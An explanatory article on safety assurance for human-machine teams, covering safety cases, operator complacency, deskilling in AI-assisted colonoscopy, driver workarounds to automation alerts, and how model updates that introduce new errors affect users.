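# Safety assurance for human-machine teams in which people and machines both adapt

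## What safety assurance is, and why it assumes a system that stays the same

A human-machine team is a group of people and automated systems that share a task and depend on each other's actions. Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For decades, engineers have done this for aircraft, reactors and factory machinery, mostly by examining a finished design before anyone relies on it. A team is hard to examine that way because it keeps changing afterwards. People learn, become less careful and find shortcuts, while makers retrain the machines and some machines adjust themselves.

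### Three teams, and three ways of sharing a decision

In cancer detection, for example, software marks suspicious areas on a scan and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. Maathuis (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, counts radiologists and their AI tools among today's human-AI teams. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, describe robotic co-workers in factories that operate within a person's reach, handle the same objects and learn new tasks by watching somebody perform them. In the river rescue described in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), several drones search for a victim and may then help the responders deliver a flotation device.

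Some researchers reserve the word "team" for people working with machines that act more like colleagues. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (2025), a NASA-led paper on electric air taxis, hold that a machine teammate needs more freedom to act, decide and learn than current systems have. A tool that marks scans would probably not qualify. The wider definition seems more useful for safety, though, because a radiologist can come to depend on a tool that has no independence.

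Teams also differ in who decides. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, who build drone systems for emergency crews, distinguish three arrangements in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022). With a human in the loop, a person decides at key points, so a drone that detects a possible victim waits until the operator dispatches it. With a human on the loop, the drone acts by itself and the operator supervises. In human-machine teaming, both sides take part in planning. The operator can redirect the drones, and a drone signals for support when its confidence is low.

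How a human-machine team can fail depends on who makes the decisions. A person in the loop can choose badly, and a supervisor can step in too late. When people and machines plan jointly, their plans can also conflict. Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrate such a conflict with the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. An automatic system, using a wrong value for the angle between the wings and the airflow, pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Its designers had given it no way to detect that the pilots were struggling against it.

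### From hazard to certificate

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines most of the terms safety engineers use. A hazard is an object, event, activity or situation with the potential to cause harm. On the assembly line, it might be a powered arm sweeping through the space where a worker's hands are. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A safety requirement is a condition that contributes to safety when the system meets it, such as a cap on the arm's speed whenever the worker stands close. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that people may use a system under stated conditions.

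The tolerable likelihoods can be tiny. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, works through the usual target for commercial aircraft. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, and none of those hundred conditions should occur in the life of the fleet. Each condition then has a budget of about

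1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Testing cannot confirm a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ for software. Rushby puts the practical limit of direct measurement at about 10⁻³. He also distinguishes uncertainty about how often the system will fail from uncertainty about how far to trust the process that produced the estimate, which engineers often conflate. Engineers have to rely on reasoning for most of the gap between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁹, and that reasoning can be no more reliable than its premises.

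In standards-based certification, the maker follows a prescribed process and runs prescribed tests, but the argument linking those tests to safety is largely unstated. A safety case states that argument explicitly. Suppose a hospital wants to introduce a cancer detection tool. The claim is that radiologists using the tool will miss no more than 10 of every 100 cancers. The evidence is a trial in which twenty radiologists used the tool on old scans with known outcomes and missed 8 of every 100. The argument is that the hospital's patients, scanners and radiologists resemble those in the trial, so the miss rate should be similar. This argument also assumes that each radiologist examines the whole scan before looking at the tool's marks, as the trial protocol required.

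Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, writes a case of this kind as a formula:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Here S is the system, R is the claim, the A's are the assumptions, and ⊢ means that the claim follows from everything to its left. Suppose that after a year the radiologists look at the marks first and only glance at the rest of the scan. The software has not changed, and the trial result is still correct for the trial. But one of the A's is now false, so R no longer follows. The miss rate may still be 8 in 100, or it may now be 15 in 100, and nobody can tell which from the safety case.

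The safety case still fails if an analyst counts the radiologist as part of S. The Ministry's definition of a system allows this, since it can include personnel and procedures, but S itself has then changed and the evidence is about an earlier version of it.

### The premise of a finished system

Rushby's 2007 paper states that conventional certification assumes the system is fixed and engineers can anticipate and counter in advance every circumstance it will meet. Eder and colleagues found the same assumption in the guidance for collaborative robots that the International Organization for Standardization was drafting in 2014. Under that draft, analysts needed the hardware, software, workplace and task to be fully defined before deployment. Eder and colleagues thought this "inherently at odds" with robots that workers teach on the job, because the worker then defines the task after the analysis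 is complete.

Even when assessors watch a human demonstrate a task safely, a robot that learns from the demonstration can move in a way that no one has assessed. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration. The robot's hand moved quite differently from the demonstrator's because its grip and structure were different.

The same premise applies to people. As Neogi and colleagues point out, US airworthiness rules implicitly treat the aircraft as a tool of a pilot who is responsible for its safe operation. When analysts assess the hazards of a new design, they must write down how they expect the crew to respond to each failure, but crews do not always respond as expected. After the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, airworthiness authorities asked two committees of the standards body SAE to address this problem.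 In May 2025, the industry still had no well-established document on how to validate these expectations.

The premise is still defensible. Rushby judged in 2008 that traditional methods had become effective enough that accidents seldom occurred in the operating conditions designers had anticipated. He expected software failures to come mainly from broken assumptions, and gave the example of a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005. The restart routine in a unit that supplied motion data worked only if at most one of the unit's accelerometers was faulty. Two were, so the autopilot responded to essentially random inputs. An assumption about how carefully people check a screen can also fail without anyone noticing.

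Trying to stop people from adapting would also be a mistake, because improvisation helps keep flights safe. Neogi and colleagues cite research on major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or defined procedure for the malfunction. A safety case that depends on operators always behaving as they did in the trial loses the benefit of their improvisation.

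### Four kinds of change

People get better at a task and drift away from the procedure without anybody deciding that they should. How fast this happens is uncertain. The editorial *Embodiment and Co-adaptation Through Human-Machine Interfaces* describes adaptation in one cooperative human-robot task as "rather fast", but that finding comes from 18 participants and is little guide to habits that form over years in a clinic. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) works through an imagined air traffic tool that recommends a landing order. If its recommendations are repeatedly incomprehensible, the controller may start to ignore them, or may follow them without understanding them. Usually nobody records the change. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which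 would help, although a log of accepted recommendations cannot show whether the controller understood them.

An update is a deliberate change to a deployed machine, such as a retrained model or new software. The maker normally decides on it, sometimes with the customer's agreement, and it takes effect all at once on a known date. It is the best documented of the four kinds of change. Under the Ministry's rules, contractors keep a record of the exact configuration of each item delivered, log every modification, and review the safety case after a change. If they install the change themselves, they must also plan, as far as is reasonably practicable, for a return to the previous configuration. These records cover only what the contractor supplied, so they don't include the radiologist's habits.

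Some machines change without a new release. In online learning, a machine changes its own parameters while in use. Other machines reconfigure themselves, for instance after a fault. These changes can take a fraction of a second or a whole shift. Either the maker fixes the rule for changing in advance or a worker triggers the change with a demonstration, and in both cases the particular result may go unapproved. The change is recorded only if the machine keeps a log. There is no sharp line between these changes and ordinary updates. *Certifying for the Unexpected* (Rushby, 2008) places adaptive systems at the far end of a continuum that includes software configured at loading time. An individual system may configure itself only once, at installation, which makes testing hard, so Rushby proposed moving part of the certification check to run time.

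The workplace can change too. A hospital may drop its second reader, a factory may speed up its line, or a rescue service may give one operator six drones instead of three. Managers decide on these changes, which can take effect overnight or over months. Rosters and memos record them, but safety engineers often never see those documents. The Ministry requires contractors to monitor in-service changes that are visible to them, but many workplace changes are not. The pace of work alone can matter a great deal. Larwood and colleagues took their example from an incident in December 2023, when a controller with a complex and heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency.

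People and machines also change over time in response to each other, which is called co-adaptation. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give an example of the machine's side, in which a drone system that detects slower human responses might adjust the type and frequency of its alerts. If the operator then got used to the new alerts, the response times that the system measures would change again. Explaining the result would require records of both the machine's settings and the operator's behaviour. Recording the operator's behaviour means monitoring people at work, which *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems (2025)* treats as necessary in close teaming, partly for safety assurance.

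Research on co-adaptation is still unsettled, and so is its vocabulary. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines it as two or more parties changing their behaviour or mental models at the same time, while they collaborate, in response to changes in the task or team. van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021), in *Becoming Team Members*, treat it as one of two stages of "co-learning". In the other stage, partners sustain what works by communicating about it. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, a review that tabulates 77 reports, note that many researchers use the two words interchangeably. Many of those studies had a few dozen participants or fewer, so they are better evidence that co-adaptation happens than of how large its effects are in a working hospital or factory.

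### Evidence about one pairing

Safety engineers have long known that safety evidence applies to a particular setting. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that may be physically the same in a retirement home and in a factory but presents different hazards in each. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) concludes more generally that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. In a human-machine team, people and machines are each a large part of the other's context.

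Suppose the maker of the detection tool releases four versions and, to simplify, that radiologists pass through three stages: new to the tool, practised with it, and so used to it that they check less. That makes twelve pairings of version and stage, of which the hospital's trial examined one. Freezing the software would cut the number to three. Some of the untested pairings will be similar enough to the tested one for the trial's evidence to apply, but it is hard to know which.

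There is little guidance on that question. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Human/machine interactions*, part of the University of York's assurance guidance, sets the objective of identifying deviations that arise between people and machines, but in a copy from November 2025 the entry for practical guidance says only "To be determined". CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, a project summary from a robotics consortium at the US Naval Postgraduate School, says that current methods, including the US military's system safety standard, are inadequate for human-machine teams. McDermid and colleagues are less pessimistic and think that established methods will work if engineers supplement them.

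The untested pairings are ordinary. When the hospital installs version 2, its radiologists will have a year of habits from using version 1, but the people who tested version 2 may never have used the tool before.

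## How people change when they work with automation

Some of the habits radiologists carry over from version 1 may be useful. After a year, they may know which scans the tool handles badly and examine those more carefully. They may also have stopped looking at the areas it leaves unmarked. The same radiologist can develop both habits, and an overall miss rate would not show their separate effects.

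### Learning where the machine fails

People learn a machine's weaknesses mainly by seeing its mistakes, so how fast they learn depends on how soon those mistakes are discovered. A radiologist can often dismiss a detection tool's false mark within seconds, but a cancer the tool missed may take a year or more to discover. Radiologists could therefore become good at dismissing false marks long before they know which cancers the tool tends to miss.

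Even when feedback is quick, people may adapt only partly at first. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose moves with AI advice that became much worse after the twentieth trial. In the ten trials before the change, 69.6% of their final moves were advantageous. The share fell to 20.8% in the next five trials and rose to 32.8% in the five after that. Of 48 participants with a high enough baseline for comparison, only four returned to at least 90% of their baseline. Their unaided first answers showed no comparable drop, so the decline came from how they used the advice. Ten trials are too few to show how far they would eventually have recovered.

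People make a team safer when they correct machines' mistakes, and some jobs consist largely of this work. Fortune (2019) described an Amazon warehouse worker named Taillon who entered the robots' fenced area to pick up fallen items and clear traffic jams. If a manager cut her job because the robots seemed reliable, they would become less reliable, because her work helps keep them running.

### How much worse a machine has to get

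A machine can also become less reliable without warning, leaving people to infer the change from its errors. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated how large the decline must be before people judge that the machine has failed. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. Participants checked individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become worse overall. Each participant completed 12 such scenarios.

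Tan and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability that a person has reported failure by a given trial:

P(report) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β × loss))

Loss is the fall in reliability in percentage points, α sets how readily people report failure when nothing has changed, and β sets how steeply reports rise with the loss. The probability of reporting a failure reaches 50% when the loss equals −α/β, which Tan and colleagues call the operational detection threshold. After 100 trials, the threshold was about 4.6 points for the 90% aid (α = −2.359, β = 0.514) and about 2.5 points for the 75% aid. After 20 trials, the thresholds were 15.7 and 18.2 points respectively, but these are extrapolations because no participant faced a loss greater than 10 points.

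The same curves imply that people who started with the better aid were better at telling real deterioration from none. When the aid had not deteriorated, a typical participant still had about a 31% chance of reporting failure by trial 100 with the 75% aid, compared with about 9% with the 90% aid. When the aid had lost 10 points, the chances were 91% and 94%, respectively. People with the better aid had a higher threshold because they were slower to call a few errors a failure, which Tan and colleagues interpret as a more conservative criterion for reporting.

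Some caution is reasonable when the signal is so weak. A fall from 90% to 85% means about 15 errors in 100 trials instead of 10, and chance alone typically moves the count by about three either way.

Workplace thresholds are probably higher than these, because the participants knew that the aid might deteriorate and had the task of watching for it. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a test bed for studying whether people's trust matches a system's behaviour, provides a small piece of evidence. In 16 of the 25 cases where the machine's side got worse, the measure of the human side did not change at all. This was true of both experts and non-experts.

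### Complacency, and when it is reasonable

Complacency is when people check a machine less because they have come to expect it to be right. A long run of correct outputs usually causes it. It can lead to serious errors even when people know they are responsible for checking. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object.

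*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a field study of ordinary driving, gives some idea of how quickly attention declines. Researchers lent Volvo S90 cars to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that controls speed and keeps the car in its lane while the driver remains responsible. Analysts used video to measure how often drivers were using their eyes and hands for something else, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent distracted in this way on limited-access roads, such as motorways.

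| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

In groups A and B, drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it during the first two weeks, and more distracted with it in the last two. Group C was highly distracted with it from the start. This looks like complacency developing within two weeks or sooner, but the data are limited. In the second half of the trial, group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes. A few long meals eaten while driving could account for much of the rise in group B, where nearly all the distraction in that period was eating, grooming and similar activities. Drivers also chose when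 to switch the system on, and may have chosen the easiest stretches of road.

Group C's result is even harder to interpret because these drivers drove more than twice as long in total as either of the other groups, and their training emphasized the system's benefits more. Volvo had also updated the software twice by then. Reagan could not say for sure that the software changes explained the differences between groups, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

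One objection to the idea of complacency is that the word can be applied to people who are dividing their attention reasonably. Time spent checking one thing is time not spent checking another. Suppose one tool makes one error in every 20 cases and a second makes one in every 1,000. If checks take equally long and work equally well, a worker will find, on average, 50 times as many errors per minute by checking the first tool. A worker who mostly checks the first tool is using the time well, but will probably miss the second tool's next error, and an investigator may then blame complacency. Showing that somebody checked too little requires a standard for how much they should have checked, given the error rate, the harm from a missed error and what else they had to do.

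The objection seems right about many radiologists and controllers, who have other demanding work to do. It is weaker for the Volvo drivers, who gave much of their freed attention to phones and food. It also applies only while the machine stays as reliable as people believe. A level of checking that suited last year's error rate can be far too low if the machine has since become less reliable without anyone noticing, and Tan and colleagues' thresholds suggest that small declines can go unreported for a while. Reduced checking also changes the team's joint risk, even when people have sensible reasons for it.

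### Taking more risk, and working around safeguards

Complacency means expecting the machine to be right. In risk compensation, people take more risk because they expect something to protect them if things go wrong. The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Reagan and colleagues cite earlier field research in which drivers using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, left larger gaps and braked more gently. Other studies found that drivers using it also did more things unrelated to driving. Such protection can still make driving safer overall if the extra risk drivers take offsets only part of the benefit.

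Reminders to pay attention also protect drivers, and drivers can learn to rely on them. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people through their first month with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system. When Autopilot sensed no force on the steering wheel, it displayed a message and a flashing light. If the driver did not respond, it added tones, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

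Between the first week and the fourth, reminders that ended at the first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles of Autopilot use, while escalated alerts fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Lockouts fell from nine to one, though a single driver accounted for 12 of the month's 16. Drivers seem to have learned how long they could look away before the alerts escalated. In the periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and glances away from the road and the display rose by 9 points.

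Mueller and colleagues conclude that robust safeguards can lead drivers to behave more safely, and the fall in escalated alerts supports this. But it is unclear whether shorter, more frequent lapses are safer than fewer long ones, and a study of 14 drivers over 12,161 miles was too small to settle that with crash data. The study also had no comparison group without reminders, its drivers were still getting used to an unfamiliar car, and the detailed observations covered only the seconds around each alert.

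Some drivers also found workarounds that satisfied the safeguard without the behaviour its designers wanted. The Autopilot system in these cars measured force on the wheel, which is only a rough sign of attention. Drivers stopped 3% of the reminders by moving the wheel with a knee or another body part, and at least 14% by turning a scroll control on the wheel. In about half of the first-stage cases where analysts could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the reminder began. A safeguard that often interrupts people who are complying gives them a reason to look for the quickest way to silence it. If somebody records such workarounds, designers can use them to find where a safeguard is badly matched to the task.

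### Faster work beside robots

Employers who speed up the work can also use up the protection that machines provide. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) studied injuries at 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020 and linked robots to a 40% decrease in severe injuries and a 77% increase in non-severe ones. According to *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), an account from Greenwood's institution, George Mason University, severe injuries, such as broken bones, make employees miss work, while non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains, may lead to lighter duties but no missed days.

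The total number of injuries could rise or fall. If a warehouse began with 100 severe and 100 non-severe injuries, these percentages would give it 60 severe and 177 non-severe, raising the total from 200 to 237. The total would fall only if severe injuries had originally outnumbered non-severe ones by almost two to one.

Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to the faster pace of work. Robots took over much of the heavy lifting and long walking, and the remaining tasks became quicker and more repetitive. In online posts that the team analysed, workers at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times higher than at other sites, and some said they "zone out". Sprains and strains increased most during peak periods such as Prime Day, which is consistent with the faster pace being a cause.

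But Amazon decided which warehouses got robots, and those sites may have differed in other ways that affect injuries. Injuries were also classed as severe based on whether people missed work. If robotic sites offered light duties more readily, fewer injured people would miss work, and some injuries would be classed as non-severe without being any milder.

The definition of a serious injury has been disputed before. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses* (2020) covered an analysis of more than 150 warehouses by the investigative news outlet Reveal. Amazon rejected Reveal's classification of serious injuries and said that the recuperation time it grants inflated the figures. Amazon has since reported that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time incidents in 2022, but this is the company's own comparison, and Burtch and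 colleagues' data do not cover that year. Burtch and colleagues provide better evidence on how injuries shift, though not enough to establish that robots caused the whole change.

Habituation is a simpler change, in which people react less to something they meet repeatedly. Evidence about habituation to nearby robots is mostly anecdotal. Taillon told Fortune that hearing robots she could not see was "a little nerve-racking at first", but that she had become used to working with them. Her habituation is probably harmless, because she wore a belt that made the nearest robots stop and others slow down or change course. Losing that fear would matter more where safety depends partly on a worker's caution, though it could also help there, because a nervous worker may be distracted or move unpredictably.

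### Loss of skill

When a machine takes over part of a task, people may get worse at doing that part themselves. This matters most when the machine is unavailable or wrong. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

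Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI for detecting growths. The AI was then on or off depending on the date, so the same endoscopists still did some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

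A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but they could not adjust for everything, and the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. The largest falls were at the centres with the highest initial rates, as we would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

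Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, lower than the 28.4% they had achieved unaided before the AI arrived. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier endoscopists may have found fewer. Endoscopists may instead have begun to look less carefully in every examination, with the AI making up for only part of the loss. The study cannot show which explanation is correct. If endoscopists were only looking less carefully, they could recover faster than if they had lost skill.

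A more recent study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. For the six experienced endoscopists, the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% in the three periods. For the seven less experienced ones, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

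The two results may be compatible, because Pedersen and colleagues measured unaided performance after the AI was gone, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once people stop using the tool. Their study is limited too, because three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and that group was gaining ordinary experience, which could hide a loss of skill. The experienced endoscopists could also have declined modestly, since the confidence interval allows for odds of detection up to 24% lower than at the start.

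Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection rates did not decline after AI was introduced, and endoscopists with high detection rates learned faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, although three years of practice would probably have improved many endoscopists anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Experienced doctors may perform worse without AI during periods when they use it regularly, but there is little evidence yet that they lose the skill permanently.

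How people use the help may matter as much as how long they have it. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 61% of the participants with an AI assistant said they used it mainly to get direct answers. Unaided performance and persistence declined mostly in this group. People who asked for hints or clarification were less likely to give up on later problems. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. Still, the result suggests that a radiologist who reads the scan before looking at the tool's marks could keep more skill than one who starts with the marks.

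### What an employer can measure

The override rate, which is how often people reject the machine's output, is easy to collect but informative only alongside a separate estimate of how often the machine is wrong. Suppose the detection tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and radiologists correct 80% of its errors and never reject a correct output. They override it in 8% of cases and leave an error uncorrected in 2%. A year later the override rate has fallen to 4%. If the tool is now wrong in only 5% of cases and radiologists still correct 80% of its errors, errors go uncorrected in 1% of cases. If the tool is unchanged and radiologists now correct only 40% of its errors, errors go uncorrected in 6% of cases.

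Response times have a similar weakness, since a quick approval can come from skill or from not looking. An employer can also miss a change by timing only one kind of response. When their hands were off the wheel, the Tesla drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put one back after a reminder began, in both the first and fourth weeks. But by the fourth week, they were taking their hands off again about a second sooner after the reminder ended.

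Seeded test cases measure checking more directly. The employer mixes cases with known answers into ordinary work, including some that the machine gets wrong, and counts how many of its errors people catch. Using real cases instead is slow. For example, about 1,250 examinations would be needed in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an endoscopist's detection rate from 30% to 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. Far fewer seeded cases are needed because each contains a known error, but estimates for individuals are still imprecise. Somebody who truly catches 80% of errors will usually score between about 70% and 90% on 50 seeded cases. Pooling a whole department's results would give a steadier figure. The cases also have to look ordinary, because people who recognise a test will check more carefully than usual.

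People's unaided performance shows what the team can do if the machine fails. An employer can measure it by scheduling sessions without the machine, much as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills. Or the employer can ask people to record their own answer before they see the machine's. This gives an unaided result for every case, but it slows the work, and people may try less hard when they know they will see the machine's answer.

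Sessions without the machine can make care worse for patients. In the Norwegian study, experienced endoscopists did no better with AI, so their patients would have lost little without it, but less experienced endoscopists found growths in noticeably more examinations when they had it. The sessions should take place while people are still using the machine on other days, because the Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell under those conditions.

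## How machine updates affect the people who use them

People who use a machine regularly get some idea of where it fails, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* gives the example of a doctor who has found a diagnostic model most helpful with older patients. An update raises the model's overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces new mistakes on older patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the model with them, so her decisions may get worse even though the model is more accurate overall.

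### Counting the new errors

Suppose the old version of a tool gets 800 of 1,000 cases right and the new version gets 850. The new version corrects 110 of the old version's 200 errors, but it gets 60 cases wrong that the old version got right. The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the updated version also gets right:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right = 740 / 800 = 0.925

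The 60 new errors occur in cases that users may have stopped checking. Suppose users catch 80% of the errors in cases where they expect the tool to fail, and 20% elsewhere. With the old version, they miss 20% of 200 errors, which is 40. With the new version, they miss 20% of the 90 remaining old errors and 80% of the 60 new ones, which is 18 + 48 = 66. The machine makes a quarter fewer errors, but users miss 65% more. They would have to catch about 63% of the new errors for the team to do as well as before. If an update corrected only ten of the old errors and added none, users would miss 38.

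Engineers can discourage new errors during training. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, L, which measures how wrong its outputs are. Engineers can add a penalty:

total loss = L + λ × D

Here D measures the new version's errors on cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much those errors count. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ preserves more of the old version's correct answers, usually with some loss of overall accuracy.

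The compatibility score is useful but crude. It counts an obvious new error the same as one that nobody would catch, and it averages over everyone who uses the tool. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) points out that an update can improve a system and still hurt individual users. A radiologist who mostly sees one kind of patient could encounter most of the 60 new errors.

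### The original experiments

The score and the penalty come from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They tested the idea with a game set on an assembly line, where participants decided whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and participants could accept it or ignore it and have the answer computed. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

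The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the machine teammate, from 80% to 85%. The study tested three kinds of update, which differed in compatibility, meaning how well Marvin's new errors matched what participants had learned about the old ones. Teams benefited from the higher accuracy when the update was compatible, but their scores fell when it was incompatible.

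The size of the effect depends heavily on the penalty for errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), a companion study by Bansal and colleagues, participants earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for computing the answer themselves. At those rates, someone who knew exactly when the machine was wrong would earn $2.40 over 75 rounds if it was 80% accurate and $2.55 if it was 85% accurate. Accepting a single wrong recommendation would erase that 15-cent gain. These payoffs are a fair imitation of work in which mistakes have serious consequences, but a more accurate update would help more often where an error is only slightly worse than having to check the recommendation.

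The companion study also suggests how much people lose when an update makes their knowledge obsolete. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then made mistakes on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to work out that Marvin failed on all small circles. The participant had immediate feedback and only three features to consider, whereas radiologists get slower feedback on far more complicated cases.

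Bansal and colleagues also retrained models for three high-stakes prediction tasks and found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. The lowest compatibility score was 0.40, meaning that the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right. If the new version is at least as accurate as the old one, a score that low is possible only when the old version was right in no more than 62.5% of cases. Good tools should score much higher, though even a score of 0.925 caused trouble in the example above.

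### New errors in newer systems

Researchers now often call these new errors negative flips. The negative flip rate is one minus the compatibility score. Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for negative flips in updates of small language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In five updates within the same model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on one set of programming problems, the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that the old versions had solved.

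Makers can easily miss changes in a machine's behaviour after an update. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found that 21% of test items changed reliably in one language model update and 28% in another. The gains and losses partly cancelled out in the average. Testing each item only once missed 42% of those that had changed.

Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading systems, but commercial models show similar changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared versions of models that grade essays. Strictness changed in all five comparisons, while agreement with human graders clearly rose in two and clearly fell in two, and the result was inconclusive in one. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 agreed with human graders more than Sonnet 4 did, but Sonnet 4.6 agreed less than Sonnet 4.5. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) found that Google's Gemini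 kept about the same overall accuracy after an update but got different tasks right. The study used only twelve tasks, so this difference could partly be chance. Stronger models have since replaced these and probably make fewer errors, but people may also check them less.

In the most worrying recent result, a simulated update improved a hospital model overall but made it worse for patients with missing data. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used hospital records to test a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission. The update added laboratory results, which some patients did not yet have three hours after arrival. Each version of the model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk. The updated model flagged more of the patients who were later admitted than a model retrained on the old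 data did. But among admitted patients without laboratory results, it flagged only 4.2%, compared with 18.8% for the retrained model. At a second hospital, the figures were 4.9% and 22.6%.

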